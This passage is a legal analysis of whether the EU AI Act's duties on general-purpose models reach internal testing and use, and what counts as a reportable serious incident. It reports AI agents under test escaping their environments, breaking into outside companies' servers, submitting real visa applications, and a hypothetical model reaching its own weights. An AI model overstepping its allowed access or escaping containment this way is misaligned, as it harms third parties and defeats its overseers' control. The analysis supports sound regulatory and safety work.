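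The exception for real-world testing offers the Commission little help. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act. The definition's boundaries are vague. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes a hospital system that collects live data without showing anyone its results, which may or may not count as real-world testing. But a break-in that the developer neither planned nor noticed is hard to describe as a way of checking compliance. Even if it counted, the exception would only lift the exclusion in Article 2(8), and the Commission would still have to show that the provider had placed the model on the market.

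The virus comparison also helps the Commission less than it seems to. EU law has separate directives on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms (2009/41) and on the release of modified organisms into the environment (2001/18). The first requires users to assess the risks and notify the authorities before first using a laboratory for such work. A provider can point out that the legislature wrote specific rules when it wanted to regulate work inside laboratories.

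### Wording: what counts as supplying a model

The Act's wording treats testing a model differently from using it for everyday work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines everyday internal use, for example when a developer's engineers write code with a model that nobody else can buy. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but argues that it mostly does.

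His argument starts with AI systems. The definition of putting into service includes a provider's "own use in the Union", so a company that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent has probably put an AI system into service. For models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, and that term's definition does not mention own use. A narrow reader will infer that the legislature left own use out deliberately.

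Pistillo suggests two ways around this difficulty. A court could read "commercial activity" as including use in the provider's own business, as another EU regulation does. He admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. He prefers an argument based on recital 97. To be useful inside a company, a model normally needs tools, permissions and an interface, which together make it part of an AI system. When the company puts that system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

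This argument's weak point is its dependence on a recital. Under *Casa Fleischhandel*, a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot create one, and the definition of placing on the market does not mention integration. A court could accept the recital as an explanation of "making available", or reject it for making own use a trigger for the duties on models when the legislature wrote that trigger only for systems. Pistillo replies that the narrow reading would produce a strange result, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a simple model but exempt one built on the most capable general-purpose model.

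Because of the words "in the Union", a company has not put its coding agent into service for its own use in the EU if only engineers in San Francisco use it. Pistillo points to Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. The Act might therefore cover an agent that runs in California and discovers a faster way to train models, if the company's Paris office then uses the discovery. But Article 2(1)(c) refers only to AI systems, so the argument from recital 97 would again have to connect it to the duties in Article 55.

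The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, alongside offering it through a programming interface or an app. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the process must be essential for providing a product or service to others, or must affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens its developer's own job applicants in Dublin would meet this condition. An unreleased model that checks every answer of a public chatbot for dangerous content arguably would too, because the chatbot could not run safely without it.

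None of this helps the Commission much with the tests of summer 2026. A company that measures how well a model hacks is not using it to run its business, and customers do not depend on the result as they do on a content filter. The Commission could reply that such tests are essential for the product because it requires them before release, but accepting that argument would leave Article 2(8) with almost nothing to exclude.

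### Scientific research and product research

A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), the exemption for scientific research, especially if it calls its model an "internal research model". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, as covering only models built specifically and solely for scientific research. Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting model or system goes on the market or into service.

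The Act defines neither scientific research nor research to develop a product. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. Research to develop a product may run at full production scale. By analogy, the exemption for scientific research would cover a small model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not a model that makes a company's training runs more efficient.

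The analogy helps on the question of purpose but is doubtful on scale, as Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. The GDPR's preamble also describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development. A court that followed the GDPR would exempt more, though it would still have to give effect to the word "sole".

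A general-purpose model that engineers use for both coding and an interpretability study does not meet that condition. The research models in the 2026 incidents are unlikely to meet it either, if their developers also used them to prepare products. How each company used its model is a question of fact that the AI Office can answer from internal records.

### Context: how a duty can look back

The surrounding provisions seem to conflict. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its release and use. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if nothing before release mattered.

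On the other side, Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so they cannot be systemic-risk models either. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". A provider would certainly quote that page in court.

A court can reconcile most of these provisions by holding that the duties take effect at release but also cover what the company did beforehand. Suppose a company trains a model from January to May, lets its staff use it from June, and releases it on 1 October. On this reading, the company has no duty under Article 55 in July, but on 1 October it must be able to show that it has already evaluated the model and dealt with the risks, including those that arose during development. If it has skipped the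 evaluation, it breaks the law by releasing the model, and running the tests in November does not undo the breach.

*Saarland* supports this reading because an evaluation of a dangerous model, like the Commission's opinion on nuclear discharges in that case, is most useful before the decision it is meant to inform. The reading would also appeal to a cautious judge because it gives recital 114 a clear meaning and leaves Article 2(8) intact.

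The drawback of this reading is that the duty depends on release, so a company that never releases the model never has to show its work.

Supporters of a broad reading can try to avoid this by focusing on the provider instead of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell systemic-risk models, so Article 55 already applies to them. Paragraph 1(b) refers in the plural to risks from the development of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so a provider already covered might have to assess everything it is developing. The sources Bloomberg quoted may have had a similar argument in mind. Article 3(63) remains an obstacle to this argument, which would also mean that a newcomer could run the same test as OpenAI without any of the same duties.

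The Code of Practice supports the broad reading in practice, if not in law. Its signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and to continuing to develop or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how they use the model to develop or evaluate other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and companies are most likely to use that ability internally. A court may reasonably ask a signatory why it agreed to these measures if it thought the law did not apply before release. The signatory can answer that a voluntary commitment may go further than the law requires.

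### Purpose: protection before anybody buys the model

If Article 55 aims to identify and mitigate systemic risks, its duties should start before release, because a model that can attack a hospital's network is dangerous before customers start to pay for it. Arnold and Llerena, who write mainly about American law, point out that companies are likely to use their most capable models internally first and may run them with fewer safeguards. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

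One question from the comparison of earlier cases is whether anyone else already has to deal with the harm. Article 2(8) leaves other EU law in force during testing, so the GDPR protects personal data that an agent steals, and national criminal law prohibits hacking. But these laws mostly address what happens after a break-in or protect particular data, and they do not require a developer to find out in advance whether its model could escape. In *SCHUFA*, a similar gap helped persuade the Court to read a definition broadly.

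Scannell told Euronews that the Act's drafters "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He meant that the law does not cover such escapes, but his remark could also help the Commission, because judges are more willing to fill a gap that the legislature did not foresee. However, the legislature did foresee testing before release and exempted it in plain words. It apparently did not foresee that a test could cause harm outside the test site, but *Commission v United Kingdom* suggests that the Court will not correct such an oversight when the wording is clear.

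The Act's other aims, innovation and the freedom of science, favour the developer. The developer can also point out that these break-ins happened during safety tests. If every dangerous test brought legal risk, companies might run fewer of them and know less about their models. This objection has less force against a duty to keep the test environment closed, because a well-contained test reveals just as much. It would be serious against a rule that punished companies for discovering bad behaviour.

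Küsters notes that aviation has independent investigators for accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. This shows that a legislature can address dangerous testing without banning it, but not that the EU legislature has done so for AI. California's law on frontier models (SB 53) expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, while the AI Act contains no such express requirement. But California adopted its law more than a year after the AI Act, so the difference is weak evidence of what the EU's drafters intended.

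### A model that the company never releases

If a company only tests such a model, a court will most likely hold that Article 55 does not apply. The company has not supplied the model to anyone, Article 2(8) exempts the testing, and there is no release to which recital 114 could apply. OpenAI's research model appears to fall in this category, as does Anthropic's unless the company later released it. A break-in at an outside company would not change the result, for the same reasons that count against the Commission official's theory.

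The answer is less certain if the company uses the model for its daily work. Suppose 3,000 employees, 200 of them in the EU, use an unreleased model for a year to write the code of the company's public chatbot. This use is hard to call research or prototyping, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that the model may already be on the market because it is used in a process essential to a product. A court could accept that view consistently with Article 2(8), which exempts activities before a model goes into use. A purposive judge would also notice that the opposite result rewards a company for keeping its most capable model to itself. This is the strongest case for applying the duties to internal use, but it is still a close one because of the text on placing models on the market.

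### An unreleased version of a released model

Developers usually save many versions of a model during training and continue to improve it after release. Whether the duties apply to an unreleased version can therefore depend on whether it counts as a separate model.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops after the start of the large pre-training run as one model. On that approach, if a company released a model in March and tests an improved version in June, it is testing a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) no longer excludes the test. The company would answer that nobody outside has received the June version. But that argument would be weak if the company had relied on the Commission's approach to avoid preparing separate documentation for every update. A court will probably agree with the Commission, at least where the new version is mostly the old model with further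 training.

The exclusion applies while a company tests an early version of a model that is not yet on the market. The early Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident may be an example. Once the company releases the model, however, it must take account of what the test revealed. A provider that had seen an early version break into a stranger's network, and released the finished model without checking whether the behaviour remained, would have a poor defence. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, so a dispute would be about whether it should have noticed earlier.

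If the new version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model, and the company has no Article 55 duties for it until release. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask both companies which pre-training run each of their research models came from.

### A released model under internal test

The Commission's case is strongest once the model is on the market, because the exclusion for testing covers only testing before that point. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the "use" of the model and does not limit this to use by customers. The provider can argue that switching off the safeguards for a test creates a different product from the one it sells, but it is still the same model, and the lack of safeguards is a reason for more care.

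The Commission may be able to bring a case against OpenAI on this basis over GPT-5.6 Sol. It would first have to establish that the model was already on the EU market during the relevant test, because SiliconANGLE described it as public on 21 July but the problems began in May. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI should have assessed the risk of running a released model in that environment without its usual safeguards. It would not have to prove that Sol caused most of the damage, because this argument applies whatever the other model did.

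The dates also matter for Anthropic, which ran the four tests as part of a set it regularly uses before release. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was not yet on the market when Anthropic tested it, it belongs with the early versions, and Article 2(8) applies.

### What developers would have to do

| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that the company never releases | No duties under Article 55 | Assess the risk of escape before the test, secure the environment and monitor the model |
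| Daily internal use of such a model | No duties under Article 55 | Evaluate the model before staff get access, then monitor how they use it |
| Testing an early version before the first release | Finish the evaluation by the release date | Assess the risks from the start of pre-training |
| Testing a new version of a released model | Evaluate the version before customers get it | Update the assessment before the test |
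| Testing a released model | Assess the model as customers use it | Also assess the test, including any safeguards the company switches off |

On the narrow reading, a company can choose its own precautions until shortly before release. On the broad reading, before it starts an internal test or gives its engineers a new model, it would have to establish what the model can do, what it can access, and who will notice if it goes beyond that. During use, the company would have to keep logs, watch for attempts to leave the permitted environment, and protect the model against theft. It would also have to stop or change the activity if the risk became unacceptable.

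Under a broad reading, a court could expect a new assessment when the danger changes, for example when a company gives a model internet access, lets it run overnight without supervision or switches off a safeguard. For the hacking tests of 2026, that would have meant checking before the first run that the test environment had no way out to the internet. A court could not sensibly require a full evaluation of every saved version. If a company saves 400 versions during training and each evaluation takes ten days, testing them one after another would take almost eleven years.

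## What counts as a serious incident

After a model causes problems outside the company, its provider has to decide whether Article 55(1)(c) requires it to report a serious incident to the AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared jurisdictions in July 2025 and found that only the EU and China required such reporting for general-purpose AI.

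Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them as confusing.

### A system's failure and a model's provider

The European Commission acknowledged in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems. It referred model providers to the Code of Practice and its guidelines. On the narrowest reading, a company that sells only access to a model has no AI system, so it has nothing to report. A court would almost certainly reject this reading, because Article 55(1)(c) would then require hardly anything. Recital 115 also calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

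The mismatch matters less when a model is running, because an agent with tools and permissions is probably an AI system even inside a laboratory.

It is less clear whose systems count. A narrow reading would include only the provider's own products, such as its chatbot, while a broad reading would also include everything other companies build on the model. The broad reading is better here. The European Commission points out in its guidelines that, under recital 97, the rules for models also apply when a model forms part of a system. The provider is also often the only company that can tell whether separate complaints have the same cause.

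The definition also does not specify where the harm must occur. Suppose a model's faulty advice kills a patient in São Paulo, and a hospital in Lisbon uses the same model. A narrow reader could argue that the Act covers only harm inside the EU, because makers of high-risk systems report to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. But Article 55 has no such rule, and the AI Office would want to know about the death before the same thing happens in Lisbon.

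### How long the causal chain may be

Whether an error counts as a serious incident depends mostly on how serious the resulting harm is, because almost any error can qualify as an incident or malfunction. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system malfunctions when one of its functions does not perform as intended or when it falls short of the performance stated in its documentation. The guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

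Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. If a criminal gets a model to write malware that stops a hospital's ventilators, a narrow reader would say that nothing malfunctioned, because the model did what the criminal asked. The Commission's draft includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes harm due to users' "wrong, unexpected use". A broad reader could add that the model fell short of its stated performance, because the provider had documented that it refuses such requests. That argument is convincing where safeguards failed, but weaker for a model released without any.

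The Commission tests causation by asking whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident. The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on a system's faulty analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment.

This test does not limit how remote a cause can be. Suppose a chatbot gives a man the wrong time for his last bus, he walks home, and a car kills him. Without the error he would be alive, but few people would want the provider to have to report his death. A narrow reader could cite *Dumortier* (64/76, 1979), where the Court held that the EU must compensate only sufficiently direct consequences of unlawful legislation. A court could not simply copy that rule, because the AI Act includes the word "indirectly". It would more likely ask whether the error could foreseeably cause this kind of harm, which would cover wrong drug doses but not the wrong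 bus time.

The Commission's draft also accepts an error as a probable cause if the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without it. This test can miss errors that are visible only in statistics. Suppose hospitals use a dosing tool on 100,000 patients and 600 die, when 500 normally would. The chance that the tool caused any given death is 100 in 600, or about 17 percent. No single death passes the test, although the tool probably caused about 100 of them. A court should avoid this result by asking whether the tool led to anybody's death, since the definition requires "the death of a person" and not of an identified person.

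### Irreversible disruption and damaged data

A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. If an AI system cuts off electricity to five million people for three days, the disruption is plainly serious, but it is arguably not irreversible because the power comes back.

Someone reading the Act broadly could argue that a blackout's consequences are irreversible because factories cannot recover the lost days. But every disruption costs time, so every disruption would then count as irreversible. The European Commission reads the word fairly strictly. Its examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, and the loss of patient data or other essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A provider that does not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report. If somebody dies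 in the blackout, the provider has to report the death whether or not the disruption is irreversible.

The draft's main test for property damage is whether it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The cost or loss of value should also exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. The draft does not specify whether data and computer systems count as property.

Supporters of a broad reading can argue that a company's data is often worth more than its buildings, and that Article 17 of the Charter protects intellectual property as well as physical things. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides a good argument for a narrow reading, because it lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property. The legislature adopted the directive in the same year as the AI Act and evidently did not assume that "property" includes data.

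A court could reasonably distinguish between disabling a system and copying from it. An agent that wipes a company's servers makes equipment useless, while one that copies a private file leaves the owner with a working server and the original file. Calling the copying "serious harm to property" would be a very broad reading of the phrase.

### Near misses

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the United States government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government. A regulator could learn a lot from this episode, but it did not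 lead to any of the harms in Article 3(49).

The argument for including near misses rests on the purpose of reporting. The European Commission's draft guidance lists creating an "early warning system" as the first aim of the parallel duty for high-risk systems. If the duty began only after a death, the warning would come late. Supporters can also cite *Saarland*, where late information would have been of little use. The argument is stronger for systemic risks, because the first grave harm from an uncontrolled model could be a catastrophe.

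Other EU laws show how the legislature writes a duty when it wants to include potential harm.

| Law | What a company must report | Is potential harm enough? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Apparently not | "Without undue delay" |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people | Yes | 72 hours |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | An incident that has caused, or can cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Yes | 24 hours |
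| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | An incident that significantly disrupts, or could disrupt, an essential service | Yes | 24 hours |
| Medical Device Regulation | An incident that led, or might lead, to death or a serious decline in health | Yes | 2 to 15 days |

The drafting history suggests that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses deliberately. The Commission's 2021 proposal included events that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but Parliament and the Council removed those words. For high-risk systems, they also adopted the Medical Device Regulation's reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, but not its reference to what might have happened. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, by contrast, defines near misses and makes reporting them voluntary.

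The purposive argument for requiring reports of near misses is also weaker than it first appears. One death is enough for a serious incident, while a systemic risk usually concerns many people, so a report on the first death can still give early warning of many more. A court will very probably hold that Article 55 does not require providers to report near misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses.

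A provider cannot safely ignore near misses, even when it does not have to report them. Article 55(1)(b) requires it to assess systemic risks, and the fact that its model nearly caused a disaster is obvious evidence of such a risk. A provider that never recorded the event may therefore breach that duty.

### The Code's deadlines and the Commission's template

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a deadline for reporting each type of incident. The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

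| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident even without proof of a causal link, if it suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

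The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out a practical flaw in the template, which has no clear field for stating whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though a provider may have to send several reports on one incident. The law firm also compares the rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing with the GDPR, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions.

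Three of the four rows closely follow the Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems. The row on cybersecurity does not, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code of Practice's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a narrow reader can argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that have already led to one of the four statutory harms. But the limit would then have little effect, since stolen model weights rarely lead to such harm in the first week.

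The drafters more likely meant such breaches to count as serious incidents in themselves. They also asked for the Code to be given a "purposive interpretation" so that it stays effective as AI develops. That may settle what a signatory has promised to do, but a voluntary code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to a regulation, so the Code probably goes further than the law on this point.

The Code also goes somewhat further on near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework or update their reports on a model. They do not have to report a near miss by itself, but they may have to mention it after a serious incident if it forms part of a related pattern. The AI Office could therefore first learn of the warning signs after the harm has happened.

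### "Without undue delay"

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The GDPR uses the same phrase for personal data breaches, and adds that a company should notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and must give reasons if it takes longer.

A provider can argue that the legislature set time limits elsewhere and chose not to set one for model providers. Investigating a model's behaviour may also take longer than investigating a stolen laptop. The Commission can reply that both the GDPR and the rules on high-risk systems allow incomplete first reports, so a company need not finish its investigation before reporting.

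Courts will probably treat the Code's deadlines as a rough guide, even for companies that did not sign it. The legislature thought 15 days was long enough for the makers of high-risk systems, including firms much smaller than OpenAI. A provider that took a month would need a specific reason.

The start of the reporting period may be harder to settle than the length of the delay. If the period begins when the provider actually knows of an incident, the months before Anthropic discovered its January incident do not count. On a broader reading, it begins when the provider should have known. A court may not need the broader reading, because Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of incidents, and a company that never looks at its logs can breach that requirement even if it never reports late.

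### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. It does not appear to have disclosed which provision of EU law it relied on. California officials said the same event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters disagrees that the breach was reportable.

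Even leaving aside the exemption for testing, the definition offers support for both broad and narrow readings. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Nobody is known to have died, and the disruption was not irreversible. Copying code is a weak example of harm to property. The case for property damage is stronger if the company had to rebuild the servers, though they would still be usable afterwards. If the servers held personal data, the agents' access to it may also have infringed the GDPR, which would make the clause on fundamental rights relevant.

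The second half of Bastians and Herbosch's thesis is easier to accept. Suppose two agents escape in the same way, but one reaches a server containing customers' addresses and the other reaches a server containing only published software. The first escape may be reportable and the second probably isn't, although both reveal the same fault in the model and in the test environment.

On 7 September 2026, the Commission confirmed OpenAI's other report, about the German-language wiki, but did not say when OpenAI had filed it. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file it, because no published account describes a death, damaged infrastructure, serious harm to property or a relevant breach of EU law. He suggests that a narrow reading of the definition would have looked bad because OpenAI had just promised to disclose more.

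OpenAI may have made both reports as a precaution, and the next company may choose not to report. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites legal experts who question how far the EU's powers extend to such cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events.

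### A contained escape

Suppose a company tests a model that it already sells, so the testing exemption does not apply. The model gets out of its isolated environment through a flaw and spends six hours on the company's internal network. It opens the storage that holds its weights, but engineers disconnect it before it sends anything out.

Nobody outside the company has suffered harm, so under the Act this is a near miss that the company does not have to report. A court could decide otherwise only by reading "leads to" as "could lead to", wording that the legislature removed.

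A company that has signed the Code of Practice is in a different position, because the Code defines exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer", including by the model itself. The model had access to the weights, so the company should report the incident within five days, even though the weights never left its premises. If the model had only read a harmless file, even a signatory would probably have nothing to report. In both cases, the company must reconsider its risk assessment, because it now knows that its isolation of the model can fail.

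### Stolen weights

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a model that cost €300 million to train. The provider still has its copy, and its customers notice nothing. The hackers can remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, but they have not done so yet.

A narrow reader has two objections to calling the theft a serious incident. First, weights in storage are not an AI system, and nothing in the model malfunctioned. Second, nobody has suffered one of the four harms, unless the theft itself seriously harms the provider's property. If the theft reduces the model's value by €60 million, the loss is 20 percent of the training cost, well above the draft's 5 percent floor. But the provider can still use the model as before, so the loss does not meet the draft's main test.

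A broad reader could argue that the weights are valuable because they are secret, so losing that secrecy is serious harm. This argument might work, but it would make the reporting duty depend on the company's finances, when the AI Office is worried about what the thieves will do next. The Act probably does not require a report until somebody uses the weights to cause harm, and by then the warning may be useless.

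The gap is smaller in practice because signatories of the Code must report the theft within five days, and the Commission can demand information from any provider under Article 91. The theft may also show that the provider breached its separate duty to protect the model. But a provider that has not signed the Code could keep the theft quiet, and the Commission cannot ask about it without knowing that it happened.

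### A hospital outage

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a maintenance assistant built on a systemic-risk model. On 3 March, the model misreads an instruction and the assistant deletes part of a hospital's patient database. The hospital's systems are down for 30 hours, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. One patient dies after a journey 25 minutes longer than usual.

The assistant is an AI system and it plainly malfunctioned. The disruption was serious, but it was not irreversible if the hospital restored everything from its backups. If the backups failed for 2 percent of 400,000 records, the hospital permanently lost 8,000 records, which the European Commission counts as irreversible. The model made the same error in both cases, so whether the disruption was irreversible depends on the quality of the hospital's backups.

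The patient's death probably makes the incident reportable anyway. If doctors think the patient would have lived without the delay, the error led indirectly to the death. The provider may object that the hospital ignored its instructions and let the assistant delete files without human approval. On a narrow reading, this is unexpected use, which the Commission's draft excludes. But people often approve an assistant's actions without checking them, or switch the checks off, so a court could well find such misuse foreseeable. The software company may share the blame for giving the assistant permission to delete records, but that does not remove the provider's duty to report, because an event can have several causes and reporting is not an admission of fault.

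The provider may not learn what happened for some time. If the software company takes until 21 March to trace the error to the model and inform the provider, the Code's ten-day period ends on 31 March, four weeks after the patient died.

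## Whether a developer can be fined under a reading it could not foresee

The Court's interpretations also apply to earlier events, so a provider that leaves a risk out of its assessment in 2026 may learn in 2030 that it has been in breach all along. The Commission may still be unable to fine it for those years, because the rules on penalties protect companies better than the rules on interpretation do.

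A provider facing a fine under Article 55 will probably do better to accept a broad reading of the article and contest only the fine. It could argue that judges should read the article narrowly because a breach can lead to a fine. In *Criminal proceedings against X* (C-74/95, 1996), the Court said that judges may not extend a criminal provision to the defendant's disadvantage. But the Commission also enforces Article 55 by ordering providers to mitigate risks or withdraw models, and the article's meaning can hardly depend on whether the Commission issues an order or a fine. The Court also read the ban on defeat devices broadly in a case that began as a criminal investigation.

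### Legal certainty and Article 49 of the Charter

The principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their rights and obligations. Criminal law has a stricter version. Article 49 of the Charter, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 49* page, prohibits finding anyone guilty of an act that was not a criminal offence when they committed it. The law must also define offences and penalties clearly.

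Fines under the AI Act are administrative, but the EU courts can still treat them as criminal, depending on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (C-27/22, 2023), the Court treated an Italian administrative fine of €5 million for misleading consumers as criminal under the rule against punishing anyone twice. AI Act fines can be much larger and are also meant to deter, so the courts would very probably treat them as criminal too. Developers may still not get every guarantee of a criminal trial. In *Jussila* (2006), a Finnish case about tax surcharges, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the right to an oral hearing applies less strictly outside traditional criminal law.

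The label matters even less for the ban on retroactive punishment, because the Court already applies that ban to the Commission's competition fines. In *Könecke* (117/83, 1984), it also required a "clear and unambiguous" legal basis for non-criminal penalties. Article 101 of the AI Act may fall short of that requirement in one minor respect. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for each day a company fails to comply, but only in a sentence about setting the amount. It does not itself give the Commission the power to impose them.

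### What a company with lawyers should foresee

The leading judgment concerned a cartel in district heating pipes. The Commission published a new method for calculating fines after the cartel had formed, then applied it to the companies involved. They objected that this was retroactive punishment.

In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the European Court of Justice accepted more of this argument than the lower court had. It held that a new interpretation of an offence, or a new enforcement policy, can breach the ban on retroactive punishment if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The companies still lost, because the law had always let the Commission raise fines up to a ceiling and they should have expected that it might. The court added that a law can be foreseeable even if people need a lawyer to understand it, and that professionals must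 take special care to assess the risks of their business.

*Rosneft* (C-72/15, 2017) concerned vaguer words. EU sanctions restricted exports for Russian oil projects in "shale" and in "waters deeper than 150 metres", and "financial assistance" for such exports. Rosneft, a Russian oil company, argued that even geologists disagreed about what shale is, and that the United Kingdom could not set criminal penalties before the European Court of Justice had explained these terms. The Court held that it could, because general terms always leave some grey areas and a provision is clear enough if its meaning is clear in the large majority of cases. It added that courts may clarify the rest gradually.

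Article 55 will almost certainly pass that test, because it clearly covers help with biological weapons. But *Rosneft* was about whether a state could set penalties, and the Court did not have to decide whether a particular company in a grey area deserved one. In the same judgment, the Court read "financial assistance" narrowly, excluding the processing of payments by banks, although the Commission's guidance note and three governments supported including it in at least some cases. The Court reasoned that the legislature would have used a different expression if it had meant to include payment processing.

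A provider cannot rely much on the absence of earlier cases. In *AstraZeneca* (C-457/10 P, 2012), a drug company had misled patent offices to keep cheaper medicines off the market, a kind of abuse no EU court had ruled on before. The Court upheld the fine because the company must have known that its conduct was seriously anti-competitive.

Applied to the AI Act, these judgments make some surprises much easier to excuse than others.

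| Reading a court might adopt | What a provider could have read beforehand | Could it have foreseen the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's failure can be a serious incident, although Article 3(49) refers to systems | Recital 115 and the Commission's guidelines | Yes |
| Large-scale bias can be a systemic risk | "Fundamental rights" in Article 3(65), and the Code's appendices | Probably |
| Theft of a model's weights is a serious incident in itself | The guidelines and the Code, but not Article 3(49) | Disputed |
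| Providers must report near misses | A drafting history in which the legislature deleted the relevant words | Hardly |
| Article 55 covers contained tests of a model that nobody releases | Article 2(8), and a Commission page confirming the exclusion | No |

Stolen weights are the hardest case. The European Commission wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that the duty to report covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. A provider that did not report such a theft could not claim to be surprised by the Commission's view. But it could argue, as the banks could have before *Rosneft*, that the regulator's view was wrong. If a court later agreed with the Commission, the guidelines would probably be enough to make that outcome foreseeable.

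### Intention and negligence

Article 101 expressly allows the Commission to fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Court's rulings on the GDPR show what this condition means.

Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, contested a fine of over €14 million for storing tenants' data longer than necessary, according to SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*. The European Court of Justice (2023) held that the authority had to prove fault, but set a low standard for it. PwC's *ECJ imposition of a fine only in case of wrongful infringement* explains that a company is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. The company can be at fault even if its management did not know about the conduct.

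Because of that last point, if an engineer at an AI company sees a model leave its test environment and tells nobody, the company probably cannot defend itself by saying that its board did not know.

Where a company knew all the facts and only misread the law, fault adds little to foreseeability, since both depend on what a careful company would have understood. Managing IP's *CJEU rules that legal advice cannot protect companies from antitrust fines* reported that, in a case from Austria, the Court held that companies can still be fined after law firms have assured them that their conduct is lawful. So the courts expect a provider to ask its lawyers, and then hold it responsible if they are wrong. This is harsh on a company facing a new law, but the opposite rule would let any company avoid fines by finding a lawyer to approve its conduct.

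### What a fine could cost

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is higher only for providers with turnover below €500 million.

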